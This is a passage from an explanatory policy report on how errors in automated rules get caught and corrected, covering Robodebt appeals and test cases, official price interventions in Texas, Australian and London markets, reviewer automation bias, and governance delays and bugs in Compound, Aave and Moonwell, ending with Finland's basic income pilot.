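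Kyrou, the judge who heads the tribunal, argues that these powers would have led it to confront Robodebt by March 2017. This is plausible, because a published version of Carney's ruling would have given every later appellant an argument. But, as Kyrou acknowledges, the department could still have avoided a panel ruling by settling the chosen case. He could then have warned ministers and asked the Council to investigate, though neither step would have forced the department to stop.

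The new system's early record is mixed. *Identifying and notifying systemic issues* (Kyrou, 2026) reports that the tribunal finishes more than 65,000 cases a year, but that Kyrou had issued only two notices of systemic issues by July 2026.

The first concerned income apportionment, a different method from Robodebt's averaging. Officials used it from the early 1990s to 2020 to calculate debts when they did not know exactly which days or hours a person had worked. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating these debts. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), the department announced in October that it would follow its own interpretation of the law instead.

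The Administrative Review Council's *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (2026) explains that the department had appealed and paused affected cases, but still used its own interpretation for people who wanted a decision. The Council states that an agency may appeal, ask for the ruling to be suspended or pause similar cases, but may not ignore a ruling it dislikes. The Council published this guidance on 23 June 2026, six days after the High Court of Australia settled the underlying dispute in the department's favour in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026).

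The judgment shows that an agency can lose in a tribunal and still be right about the law. If one defeat had automatically forced the department to drop its interpretation, it would have abandoned a lawful rule. A pause avoids that mistake and stops the agency from collecting possibly unlawful debts, but people had to wait almost 22 months for the High Court's ruling.

Kyrou's second notice is about the tax office automatically using people's tax refunds to pay off family benefit debts, even when they have already agreed to a repayment plan. The tax office's letters do not mention any way to challenge this, and both agencies argue that the tribunal has no power to review it. A member of the tribunal's registry staff noticed the pattern. The Council opened an inquiry in November 2025, which was still under way in July 2026.

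Publishing appeal rulings does little when people do not know they can appeal, as in Michigan. It may even make matters worse when the rulings are wrong. The Dutch Council of State's decisions were public, and lower courts used them to reject claims from more parents.

### Test cases and class actions

A test case asks a court to decide a question that affects many people. Amato's case succeeded, but an agency can prevent a ruling by giving the claimant what they want. Madeleine Masterton challenged her Robodebt in the Federal Court in early 2019, months before the government conceded Amato's case. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, and her case ended without a ruling on averaging. A law could prevent this by letting the court decide whether a method is lawful even after the agency has cancelled the claimant's debt.

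Test cases also need funding. The Ombudsman suggests that agencies create test case programmes with their own funding and points out that the tax office has long had one. However, an agency that chooses its own test cases can pick the facts that suit it best. An independent body with the power to choose them would be more likely to bring a case the agency could lose.

Class actions cover people who never appealed. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* reports that about 450,000 people signed on to the Australian action and puts the forgiven debts at $1.76 billion. The threat of a class action also changes the calculation in the table above, because an agency may have to repay the 196.8 million that individual appeals did not recover.

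Legal actions are slow, and even a successful one may leave people out. Australians who did not register by May 2026 cannot receive a payment from the new settlement. The government will pay up to $60 million to administer the settlement, equal to about an eighth of the compensation.

Parliament can also limit what people gain from winning in court. In late 2025 it retroactively validated past uses of income apportionment, which affected up to 3 million people, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026). The government instead offers payments of up to $600 for each eligible debt, but only to people who apply. The Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* reports that the median debt is $330 and the average debt is 19 years old. Few people would find it worthwhile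 to search for old payslips and appeal over that amount.

### Suspending recovery

The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia, which now pays benefits, normally not collect a debt while the person disputes it. The student in the earlier example could then wait for a decision without losing money she needs for rent, and the agency would no longer have its reason to delay.

Suspending collection only when someone disputes a debt does not protect people who never respond. To protect them, Michigan would have had to confirm that each person had received the notice, or have an official verify the debt, before taking any money.

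A government could go further and suspend collection for everyone as soon as it has serious doubts about a formula. Suppose it has issued 100,000 debts of 2,000 each, and a random check suggests that only a tenth are genuine. Suspending collection would delay 20 million in genuine debt and keep people from having to pay 180 million they don't owe. If nine-tenths of the debts are genuine, the figures are reversed, and the government would do better to keep collecting while it corrects the errors. It should therefore run the random check first, which takes only a few hundred cases.

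### Letting lost appeals force a review

An agency could also have a duty to review a rule once it has lost a certain number of appeals, but the threshold has to use a measure that would reveal a new fault. Between March 2016 and March 2017 the tribunal set aside 960 of 2,699 debt decisions (36 percent), according to The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017). Most of these decisions probably came too early to involve Robodebt. About a third of people who appealed against Robodebts also won, so a threshold based on the overall rate of defeats would not have identified the new fault.

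The reasons given for the decisions would have revealed the fault. A law could require a review when, for example, 20 decisions within a year reject the same method on the same ground. The 431 decisions on averaging amount to about 62 a year. They were probably less frequent at first, but Carney says in The New Daily's *Government has already lost hundreds of secret robo-debt appeals* (2019) that there were already a couple of hundred by September 2019. The scheme would almost certainly have crossed the threshold well before then.

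Agencies might settle cases to keep the number down, so the threshold should include settlements in which the agency concedes the disputed method. Agencies would need to keep better records for this. The Ombudsman found that up to 81 percent of benefit cases ended in a settlement at the second review, but that the four agencies it examined generally did not record the reasons in detail.

Crossing the threshold should not repeal the rule, because the tribunal may be wrong, as it was about income apportionment. Instead, the agency should have to pause collection and, within a fixed time, either change the method or take one of the cases to court. This would prevent it from accepting hundreds of defeats while continuing to use the same method.

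In the Netherlands, such a threshold would have had no effect, because the tax office was winning in court. A government would need to look for other warnings, such as judges who apply a rule while calling the result unjust, or repayment demands far larger than the amount in dispute. A demand for 8,000 over a missing 500 should prompt a review even if every court has upheld it.

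## Human vetoes over market rules: Texas electricity, Australian electricity and London nickel

An official with a veto over a program's output can stop an error for everyone at once, whereas an appeal comes after the harm and usually corrects one case. But the official can also introduce an error. In 2021 and 2022, people intervened in three markets where software normally sets or limits prices, and billions of dollars depended on their decisions.

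### Texas: a price formula that misread a blackout

Texas pays power stations only for the electricity they produce, not for being ready to produce it. To attract more supply in a shortage, the grid operator, ERCOT (the Electric Reliability Council of Texas), runs a program that raises the wholesale price as spare capacity falls. In simplified form:

price = P + r × (V − P)

P is the price set by generators' ordinary offers, and r is the estimated chance that power will run out. V is the "value of lost load", the price a customer would pay to keep the power on. In February 2021 V was $9,000 per megawatt-hour, which was also the highest price the state's regulator, the Public Utility Commission, allowed. If P is $200 and r is 10 percent, the price is $1,080. During a blackout power has already run out, so r should be 100 percent and the price $9,000.

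On 15 February a winter storm froze almost half of the state's generating equipment. ERCOT cut off customers to save the grid, which came within five minutes of total collapse. Yet the price at times fell to about $1,200. With P at 200, that price implies a risk of only 11 percent. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024) gives ERCOT's explanation. ERCOT was holding some power in reserve to keep the grid stable, and it believed the program treated those reserves as a sign that the blackouts had ended.

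That evening the commission ordered ERCOT to make prices reflect the power cuts. ERCOT entered a value into the program by hand, which raised the price to $9,000. The consultancy LEI, working for a power company, later estimated that prices would otherwise have averaged $2,404 until the morning of 19 February. The low price was the fault the commission wanted to fix, so that figure doesn't show that the order was a mistake. But the benefit of the high price is uncertain, because frozen power stations could not start at any price.

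### The price after the power cuts ended

ERCOT withdrew its last instruction to cut power at 11:55 p.m. on 17 February but kept the price at $9,000 until 9 a.m. on 19 February. According to Watson (2021), ERCOT's chief executive, Bill Magness, made the decision after consulting the commission's chair. Magness feared a return to outages and called it "a judgment call". Large factories had reduced their use so that homes could reconnect sooner, and were reselling their electricity at the high price. If the price had dropped, they might have restarted too early. Carrie Bivens of Potomac Economics, which monitors the market for the commission, opposed the extension but could not block it.

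In March Potomac Economics (2021) argued that the commission's order applied only while customers were cut off, and that the extension had overpriced energy by $16 billion. Correcting the error would move much less money, because many companies both buy and sell power. Suppose a company needs 100 megawatt-hours and generates 80 itself. At $9,000 per megawatt-hour, it pays $900,000 and receives $720,000, a net cost of $180,000. At $1,000, its net cost is $20,000. The higher price therefore adds $800,000 to what the company pays for power, but only $160,000 to its net cost.

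After such offsets, Potomac put the effect of its recommended corrections at $5.1 billion, including $3.2 billion for energy and about $1 billion for payments to generators for power that nobody needed. The remaining $0.9 billion came from a separate fault, in which ERCOT had priced reserves above $9,000, making backup power more expensive than energy itself.

The commission refused to reprice the energy. The Texas Tribune (2021) reports that the commission's new chair, Arthur D'Andrea, warned that a correction would create losers nobody could identify in advance: "You don't know who you're hurting." The commission also faced a deadline of 4 p.m. on 5 March, the day after Potomac first proposed the correction. Many firms had insured themselves against price changes with futures contracts that were due to settle then. Once those contracts had settled at the original prices, a correction could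 leave a firm with a loss and no matching gain.

The state Senate voted 27 to 3 to force a reversal, according to Power Magazine, but the bill never became law. S&P Global (2021) reports that D'Andrea resigned on 16 March after a recording revealed that he had told bank analysts he would work against repricing. The recording made it harder to accept the refusal to reprice as a neutral judgement, though it does not disprove his argument about hidden losers.

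Luminant, a power company that claimed a net loss of $1 billion, challenged the commission's orders in court. It won in 2023 but lost in the state's Supreme Court in June 2024. The judges held that the commission could put a reliable grid ahead of competitive pricing, and that courts should not second-guess whether the increase was necessary. They rejected the commission's claim that nobody could reverse the payments, noting that ERCOT's rules allow it to recalculate bills for the whole market and that it had done so shortly before the storm. The case concerned the validity of the orders, so it did not settle whether ERCOT had applied them for too long.

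Some utilities went bankrupt. The legislature offered companies a way to refinance heavy losses. In 2023 it also restricted how the commission may direct ERCOT. The commission must normally use a formal proceeding, a rule or a written order backed by a majority. It can still give verbal instructions in an emergency, under criteria it has to set beforehand.

### Australia: a price cap that drove supply away

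In June 2022 Australia's electricity market had an automatic limit on prolonged high prices. If the five-minute prices in a region added up to more than A$1,359,100 over seven days, an average of about $674, the maximum price there dropped from $15,100 to $300. Seven and a half hours at the normal maximum would trigger the limit.

According to the Australian Energy Council's *AEMO Market Suspension Report* (2022), the $300 cap dated from 2008, had never risen with inflation and was designed for short heatwaves. By June 2022, the war in Ukraine had pushed up fuel prices. A gas-fired plant that spent $400 on fuel per megawatt-hour would lose $100 on every megawatt-hour it sold at $300.

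The $300 cap took effect in Queensland on 12 June and soon afterwards in New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia. Generators then declared about a quarter of the capacity on the mainland unavailable. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) had to order power stations to run, and paid them compensation. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Unprecedented AEMO intervention in the NEM* (2022) explains that a generator could earn more by waiting for such an order than by selling at the capped price. The Australian Energy Regulator investigated reports that companies were withdrawing supply for this reason. But even a company that wasn't seeking compensation had reason to withdraw, because it could lose money by selling at $300.

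The large number of manual orders disrupted the program that normally determines which power stations run. AEMO's chief executive said the program failed to compute prices in a growing number of five-minute periods. On 15 June AEMO suspended the market in all regions, for the first time since the market opened in 1998. It continued to direct power stations and took prices from a schedule based on averages for the same time of day over the previous four weeks.

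On 22 June, AEMO published its criteria for ending the suspension. It lifted the suspension in stages, finishing at 2 p.m. on 24 June. PV Tech's *AEMO removes suspension, restores wholesale power markets in all Australian regions* reports that by then supply shortfalls had shrunk and AEMO needed fewer manual interventions. Australia came close to blackouts but avoided them.

The suspension gave AEMO control but did not change the outdated cap. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the market's rules, doubled the cap to $600 that November. It also runs a scheme that lets generators claim compensation for costs and lost opportunities from the capped period.

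Texas has since adopted a similar limit. According to the American Public Power Association, once prices have been at the new maximum of $5,000 for 12 hours within any 24, the maximum automatically falls to $2,000. This takes the decision away from officials under pressure, but an automatic cap can also worsen a shortage, as it did in Australia. Texas tries to prevent this with a law that reimburses generators for operating costs above the emergency cap.

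### London: a day of trades cancelled

The London Metal Exchange (LME) had automatic price bands, which blocked orders too far from recent prices. Nickel closed at about $48,000 a tonne on 7 March 2022 and briefly passed $100,000 the next day. A large Chinese producer had bet on a falling price, mostly through private contracts that the exchange could not see, and buyers were driving the price up.

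Traders who bet on a fall must deposit more money as the price rises. If the price rises from $48,000 to $80,000 a tonne, a bet on 1,000 tonnes requires another $32 million. The London Metal Exchange feared that demands for almost $20 billion in deposits would bankrupt several of its member firms. It stopped nickel trading at 8:15 a.m. and then cancelled all of that day's trades, worth about $12 billion. The market reopened eight days later.

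Sellers who had lost money on the cancelled trades no longer had to pay, and buyers lost their profits. The hedge fund Elliott claimed $456 million in compensation and the trading firm Jane Street about $15 million. The High Court rejected both claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The exchange's rules let it cancel trades to restore an orderly market.

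The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British exchanges, fined the LME £9.2 million in March 2025 for weak controls, not for cancelling the trades. It found that only junior staff were on duty in the early hours and that nobody had trained them to recognise a disorderly market. When the price bands blocked orders, the staff widened the bands and then switched them off instead of alerting senior managers. The exchange later cancelled the trades to try to undo the consequences of removing this safeguard.

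### How the three interventions compare

| | Texas | Australia | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The commission raised the price; ERCOT's chief executive prolonged it | The market operator | Junior staff removed the price bands; senior managers stopped and cancelled trading |
| What they knew | That customers had no power; later, only that outages might return | Which generators had withdrawn and that the software was failing | The price, but not most of the private contracts behind it |
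| How fast they acted | Within a day of the first power cuts; the price stayed at the cap for 33 hours after the last | Three days after the cap first applied | About seven hours after trading opened |
| Who bore the losses | Companies that had to buy power, with help to refinance | Largely electricity buyers, through payments to generators | Buyers whose trades the exchange cancelled |

AEMO's intervention is the easiest of the three to defend, because its staff could see that the program no longer produced usable prices and they published conditions for handing control back. ERCOT's decision to prolong the high price is the hardest to judge, because nobody knows whether the outages would have returned at a lower price.

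### Whether reviewers catch errors

These interventions took place in obvious emergencies. Most officials who check automated decisions see many routine ones and may accept them too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* with students in a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to point out some events, participants who relied on it caught about 59 percent of them, while participants without an aid caught 97 percent. Many of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong even when an employee had taken part in the decision.

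Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot provide this oversight, and that the policies may even do harm because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and later blame the reviewer. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, add that some European data-protection rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An agency could therefore weaken a person's rights by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

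Wilson and colleagues also draw on Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and performance fell in decision tasks. The combination did better where people alone did at least as well as the AI, so a human check may add the least accuracy when the program is already very good.

Three things weaken this evidence against vetoes. An agency often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its program is more accurate. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a program handles 10,000 payments correctly and then sends one month's payments at ten times the right amount. A reviewer who stops the faulty month is worth having, even if they lower the program's usual accuracy by wrongly changing a few correct payments. Finally, most experiments use questions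 with known answers, but there was no known right price for electricity on 18 February 2021.

Working conditions also matter. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked twelve experts to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the system's known weaknesses. The workshops were small and meant to gather ideas for better software, so they do not show how many more errors this strategy would catch.

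Faas and colleagues cite four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly. The LME's night staff could change the price bands but didn't know enough to use that power well, while Potomac's staff understood the Texas market but had no power over the price.

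Reviewers can catch a program's errors when they have other information about the case and the power to overrule the program. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores the risk to children in reports of abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong. The workers had the caller's account and the family's records, and they could overrule the score. The study covered one office with experienced staff, whose decisions corrected individual cases but did not fix the program.

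### When a veto corrects an error and when it creates one

The three market cases cannot show how often vetoes work, because all of them attracted lawsuits or investigations, and an official who quietly stops a bad price leaves much less of a record. The cases do suggest what separates a useful veto from a harmful one.

A veto is most likely to help when the person using it has direct evidence that the program lacks. In Texas, the commission knew that millions of people had no electricity while the formula treated power as fairly plentiful. By 18 February the power cuts were over, so that error no longer justified intervening. Magness may have been right about the risk, but he was replacing the formula's estimate with his own without such evidence.

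An override therefore needs an end condition as well as a justification. The commission mentioned customers being cut off in its order but did not specify a time or event at which ERCOT had to remove the value it had entered. If the order had required the commission to vote again once the power cuts ended, somebody would have had to answer Bivens's objection before the extra charges built up.

The timing of a reversal also matters. The LME cancelled trades within hours, before most of the payments had gone out, and still took large profits from people who had followed its rules. Texas would have had to change prices more than two weeks later, after other contracts had settled using those prices. A market could reduce this problem by marking prices as provisional whenever an official overrides the formula, and by delaying final payment until an independent monitor has reviewed them. Companies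 would then wait longer for their money, which could bankrupt a small one in a crisis.

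## Rules kept as computer code: versions, delays and emergency stops

During the Texas blackout, ERCOT's staff could raise the price of electricity by typing a value into a program. The designers of some financial programs have removed that option. These programs set interest rates and pay rewards by formula, and they run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep. People can change the rules only through steps that the code enforces, and every change leaves a dated public record.

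### How Compound changes its rules

Compound, a program for lending and borrowing digital currencies, rewards its users with COMP, a token that carries voting rights. Under Compound's published rules, anyone who holds or represents at least 25,000 COMP can propose a change. Token holders have two days to review the proposal and three days to vote. If a majority approves, with at least 400,000 votes in favour, a "timelock" holds the change for two more days, so every change takes at least a week.

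According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021), Compound's timelock was meant to keep anyone from rushing malicious code through. It also lets users who dislike an approved change withdraw their money before it applies, whereas it is harder for taxpayers to escape a new tax.

### The 2021 payout

In September 2021 token holders approved Proposal 62, which let Compound reward lenders and borrowers at different rates. Several community members had checked it, and it passed by 729,781 votes to none. After it took effect, some users could claim far more COMP than they had earned. NewsBTC (2021) quotes the programmer Kurt Barry, who traced the error to two places where the code had ">" instead of ">=".

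In simplified form, Compound calculates a reward like this:

reward = units held × (counter now − counter when the user joined)

Suppose every market's counter started at 1,000. Some users had no starting value on record, and the code was supposed to enter 1,000 for them if the counter was at 1,000 or more. Because of the missing "=", it did so only if the counter was above 1,000. In a few markets the counter had never moved, so these users' starting value stayed at zero. A user with 2 units there earned 2,000 instead of nothing.

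On the first evening, Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, estimated that at most 280,000 COMP, worth about $80 million, was at risk (The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021)). But a reserve kept refilling the account that paid the rewards. Tally Newsletter's *Issue 47* put the total at about 480,000 COMP, or about $145 million at $300 each.

A small group called the Pause Guardian can switch off four of Compound's functions immediately, but claiming rewards is not among them. Any repair had to go through the full procedure. The dates come mainly from Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), and the first from Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* (2021):

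| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 September | A developer submits Proposal 62 |
| 29 September | Proposal 62 takes effect and the overpayments begin; within hours, another developer drafts Proposal 63 to suspend all rewards |
| 6 October | The author of Proposal 63 cancels it, although it has won the vote |
| 8 October | Proposal 64 repairs the code |
| Mid-October | Holders vote on Proposal 65, which corrects users' balances |

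Proposal 63 would have disrupted other programs that collect COMP automatically for their users. Some holders voted against it because they cared more about uninterrupted service than about the tokens still at risk.

*Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* (Morris, 2021) describes how Leshner asked recipients to return the tokens and keep 10 percent, and threatened to report the rest as income to the US tax authority. Leshner soon called this message "bone-headed" and switched to a friendlier appeal, which helped, in Tally Newsletter's opinion. Users eventually returned 163,000 COMP and left another 130,000 unclaimed. About 200,000, worth roughly $60 million, remained outstanding.

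Nobody found the error in the eight days reviewers had before it took effect. The same procedure then delayed the repair for nine days. Boardroom, a platform for such votes, reports that Compound was again held up by the seven-day minimum after a later upgrade to its price data failed.

### Pauses and shutdowns

Compound's Pause Guardian can stop functions such as new loans but cannot restart them, and it can never prevent users from repaying a loan or withdrawing their money. If it abuses its power, it can inconvenience users but cannot take their deposits. But the 2021 error showed that a short list of pausable functions covers only the failures its designers thought of.

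MakerDAO, which issued a digital dollar called Dai to borrowers who deposited collateral, built a more drastic stop. Holders of its voting token could send tokens to a shutdown module, and once the module had received a set total, anyone could shut down the whole system without a vote. The program then fixed its prices, let borrowers take back any collateral beyond their debts, and let Dai holders exchange their coins for a share of the remaining collateral. The module destroyed the tokens it received, which discouraged people from using it lightly.

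Suppose a borrower has deposited ether, another digital currency, worth 150 and owes 100 in Dai. After a shutdown, the borrower recovers 50 and the Dai holders receive ether worth 100. If ether falls by 20 percent before they can sell, their ether is worth 80. The system also cannot resume, so its users have to build a new one. A shutdown may be justified if an attacker has taken control of the votes, but it would be an excessive response to a misdirected reward.

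### How a limit contributed to an error at Aave

Aave, another lending program, lets automated software adjust some parameters between votes, within narrow limits. On 10 March 2026 one of these limits contributed to an error. Borrowers on Aave can deposit wstETH, a token that slowly gains value against ether. To stop anyone from inflating its price and borrowing too much, Aave caps the ratio at which it values the token:

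cap = stored ratio + growth allowed since the stored date

The stored ratio can rise by at most 3 percent every three days. *Post-Mortem*, by Chaos Labs, the company that ran the software, explains that nobody had updated the ratio for over a year and that it needed to rise by 6.1 percent. The software raised it by only 3 percent but set the date as if it had made the full increase.

The figures here are approximate, worked back from the published percentages. The stored ratio rose from 1.157 to 1.192 when it should have reached 1.228. The software had set the date to only a week earlier, so the formula added one week's growth and capped the ratio at 1.194. The market ratio was 1.229, so Aave valued the token 2.85 percent too low.

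Aave lets outsiders pay off a risky loan and take the borrower's collateral at a discount, a process it calls liquidation. If a borrower owes 93 against collateral valued at 100, and the limit is 95 percent of that value, a 2.85 percent drop in the valuation raises the loan to 95.7 percent and the borrower loses the collateral. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports that this happened to 34 accounts with about $26 million of collateral. Rekt's *Aave* reports that the update took effect within seconds, one block after the software submitted it, and that no person reviewed it.

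Chaos Labs could correct the ratio by hand without waiting for a vote. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* reports that the liquidators made about $875,000, of which Aave recovered around 30 percent. Aave promised to repay the affected borrowers in full, using its treasury for the rest.

Chaos Labs called the failure a narrow edge case in a system that had worked for about two years. LlamaRisk, another of Aave's risk advisers, points out in its *Post-Mortem* (2026) that this was the new software's first update and that a simulation would have revealed the error. LlamaRisk also wants the right to co-sign updates, which would expand its own role, but its criticism is sound. A first update is likely to start from old data, so Chaos Labs had good reason to test that case.

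LlamaRisk recommends asking, before any such software goes live, what would happen if it made the most extreme update its limits allow. A legislature could ask the same about a minister's power over benefit parameters. Even if each number stays within safe limits, the combination may be unsafe. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) makes a similar point about AI in banks, where every component can pass its own check while the overall result breaks the rules.

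Some users suggested automatically pausing liquidations when a valuation drops abnormally. Chaos Labs replied that the cap sometimes has to be below the quoted ratio to reject a manipulated price, so a pause could switch off the protection just when Aave needs it.

### Moonwell's five-day wait

A month earlier, an approved update at Moonwell, a smaller lending program, priced a token called cbETH at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. The code treated the token's value in ether as its value in dollars. Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that Moonwell's risk manager noticed within four minutes and stopped almost all new borrowing of the token. But correcting the price required a vote and a timelock that together took five days, and liquidations continued in the meantime.

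MPost's *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident* (2026) puts the total net losses of about 181 borrowers at $2.68 million. The plan offered them $310,000 at first and the rest from future revenue. Moonwell was also left with $1.78 million of loans that nobody would repay.

Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 helped write the update. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* (2026) says the auditor who first blamed the model later conceded that senior programmers could have made the same mistake. The more useful criticism was that nobody had tested whether the new price was plausible. A check that rejected any overnight fall of more than 90 percent would have caught the error.

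### How long a change should wait

A delay protects people from hasty or hostile changes but also prolongs every error that needs a quick repair. Suppose a program's owners expect one hostile change that would cost 5,000 and four urgent repairs of faults that each cost 100 a day. A week's delay saves 5,000 by giving them time to block the hostile change, but it costs 4 × 7 × 100 = 2,800 by leaving the faults in place. If each fault cost 200 a day, the delay would cost 5,600, which is more than it saves.

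A hostile change can pass a vote. In July 2024 a group of large holders narrowly won a Compound vote to move 499,000 COMP, then worth about $25 million, into the group's own investment product. The delay before the change took effect left time to negotiate, and the proposer withdrew the plan.

Tally Newsletter suggests a fast track for emergencies that requires a larger majority. A larger majority offers little protection if people can borrow votes. Beanstalk, another blockchain program, had a fast track that let a two-thirds majority act after one day. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a malicious proposal, waited a day, borrowed enough money to buy that majority for a few seconds, and emptied the program, which lost about $180 million.

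*Adopt Optimistic Governance for Market Parameter Updates*, a December 2025 proposal by chvax.eth, suggests a different way to save time at Compound. A council of five expert organisations could change certain parameters if three of them agreed, unless holders of 400,000 COMP vetoed the change within three days. With a further one-day timelock, most changes would take about five days instead of 20 or more. Because inaction would approve a change instead of blocking it, the safeguard would depend on holders paying attention during those three days.

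The cases suggest that a small group can safely have the power to stop a function at once if it cannot use that power to take money or write new rules. Lasting changes can then go through the slower procedure. The effects of the stop must also be tolerable while it lasts. Compound can refuse new loans for a week without much harm, but a ministry that stops a benefit formula needs a fallback, such as keeping each household's payment at its last amount.

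### French tax and benefit law as code

In France, the code translates rules set by statute, whereas on Compound the code is itself the rule. Anyone who checks or amends the French code therefore has to know which provision each line comes from. Catala, the programming language for statutes, makes this easier by letting programmers place the text of each article directly above the code that carries it out. Lawyers and programmers can then check the two together, and when parliament amends an article, the programmer knows which lines to revise.

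Catala also follows the way statutes state a general rule and then list exceptions. Suppose one article sets out the invented benefit, another gives disabled people a flat 350, and a third gives students a flat 250. In most languages, a disabled student would receive whichever amount the programmer checked first. Catala stops with an error if both exceptions apply and nobody has specified which prevails. Translation reveals this gap in the law, as it does the missing birthday of someone born on 29 February.

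OpenFisca's main strength is calculating what the law required on any date. It stores each parameter as a list of dated values and can hold several dated versions of a formula. If the threshold in the invented benefit rises from 1,000 to 1,100 in March, the program calculates that a household earning 1,200 is due 220 for February and 260 for March. Researchers and public benefit calculators use OpenFisca, while the agencies that make the payments run their own systems. Comparing two independent translations of the same law into code, as with Catala and OpenFisca, can expose errors in either.

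France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 also requires agencies with at least 50 staff to publish the rules of the main algorithms they use for decisions about individuals. They must tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision and, on request, explain how the algorithm was applied to them. People can also ask for the source code, with exceptions for matters such as fraud detection. In 2018 the Constitutional Council ruled that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. That would rule out a benefit formula that keeps learning unsupervised.

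### What a version record needs

Publishing the current rule does not help someone who disputes a payment from three years ago. To check it, an official needs everything that determined the payment on that day:

| What to keep | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The legal text | Working out what the person should have received |
| The code and parameters | Reproducing what the program did |
| The input data, as they stood | Telling a wrong rule from wrong data, even after someone has corrected the data |
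| The author, approver and reason for each change | Deciding whether a surprising result was intended |

Each entry needs both the date a value takes effect and the date somebody entered it. Suppose parliament raises the threshold in June and backdates the change to March. A record with only the first date would make it look as if the ministry broke the law in April, even though it correctly applied the rule then in force. If a trained AI system sets the rates, the ministry must also store each trained version, because retraining may not reproduce it.

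Regression tests check that a change has not broken anything that used to work. A programmer stores cases with known answers, such as a benefit of 300 on earnings of 900 and 220 on earnings of 1,200, and reruns them after every change. The tests should include values exactly on a boundary, where Compound's error occurred. A ministry can also recalculate all of last month's payments with the new code and check whose payments change. A change meant for families, for example, should not alter the payments of people living alone.

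Such tests check only whether the code does what its authors believe is correct. Robodebt's averaging could have passed every test written by officials who thought averaging was lawful.

### Rolling back a benefit formula

Restoring earlier code takes minutes, but it may not restore the right payments. Suppose that all the households earn less than 1,000, and that from March a new law adds 50 a month to the invented benefit for those with children. A programmer reverses the condition, so households without children receive the extra money instead. The ministry notices at the end of May.

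| Monthly payment | With children | Without children |
|---|---|---|
| Due under the new law | 350 | 300 |
| Paid from March to May | 300 | 350 |
| Paid from June if the ministry restores February's code | 300 | 300 |
| Paid from June with corrected code | 350 | 300 |

Going back to February's version stops the overpayments but underpays families, because the law has changed since then. It is useful as a stopgap for a few days, until the ministry has tested a corrected version.

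The ministry then has to deal with three months of wrong payments. If there are 10,000 households with children, it owes them 150 each, or 1.5 million in total. It can calculate this sum from its stored data and pay it. It has also overpaid 20,000 other households by 150 each, or 3 million in total, and they have already spent much of that money.

Compound's Proposal 65 dealt with the same problem. It subtracted the excess from any rewards a user had not yet claimed. If those rewards did not cover the excess, it set the balance to zero and recorded the remainder as owed. The program had no way to collect that remainder. The ministry could similarly deduct 25 a month for six months, though not from people who no longer claim the benefit. It could also write off the debt, since the error was its own.

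Other decisions may have depended on the wrong payments. Suppose a housing subsidy falls by half of any other benefit a household receives. A household without children that was overpaid 150 therefore lost 75 of its subsidy. If the ministry takes back the full 150 and the housing office does not reopen its decision, the household ends up 75 worse off than it would have been without the error. A complete record can help officials find such cases if the two offices can match their data.

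Some effects cannot be undone. A family that fell behind on its rent in April may have lost its home by the time the 150 arrives. Repaying Aave's borrowers could cover their losses but could not reverse the sale of their collateral.

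## Pilots, experimentation clauses and regulatory sandboxes

A government may first pilot a rule on a limited number of people, because some of the harm from a faulty rule cannot be undone. An experimentation clause is a legal provision that lets an authority depart from existing law for a limited time. A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a new product under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed.

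Paying the invented benefit at 350 instead of 300 in two towns for a year would be a pilot. If the law sets one amount for the whole country, the ministry needs an experimentation clause before those towns can pay a different one. A firm would apply to a sandbox if it wanted to test an app that advises households on their claims before it has the licence advisers normally need.

### Finland's basic income experiment

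In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month whether or not they looked for work or found it. Silicon Republic reports that they were chosen at random from 175,000 unemployed people. The rest stayed on ordinary benefits and served as the comparison group.

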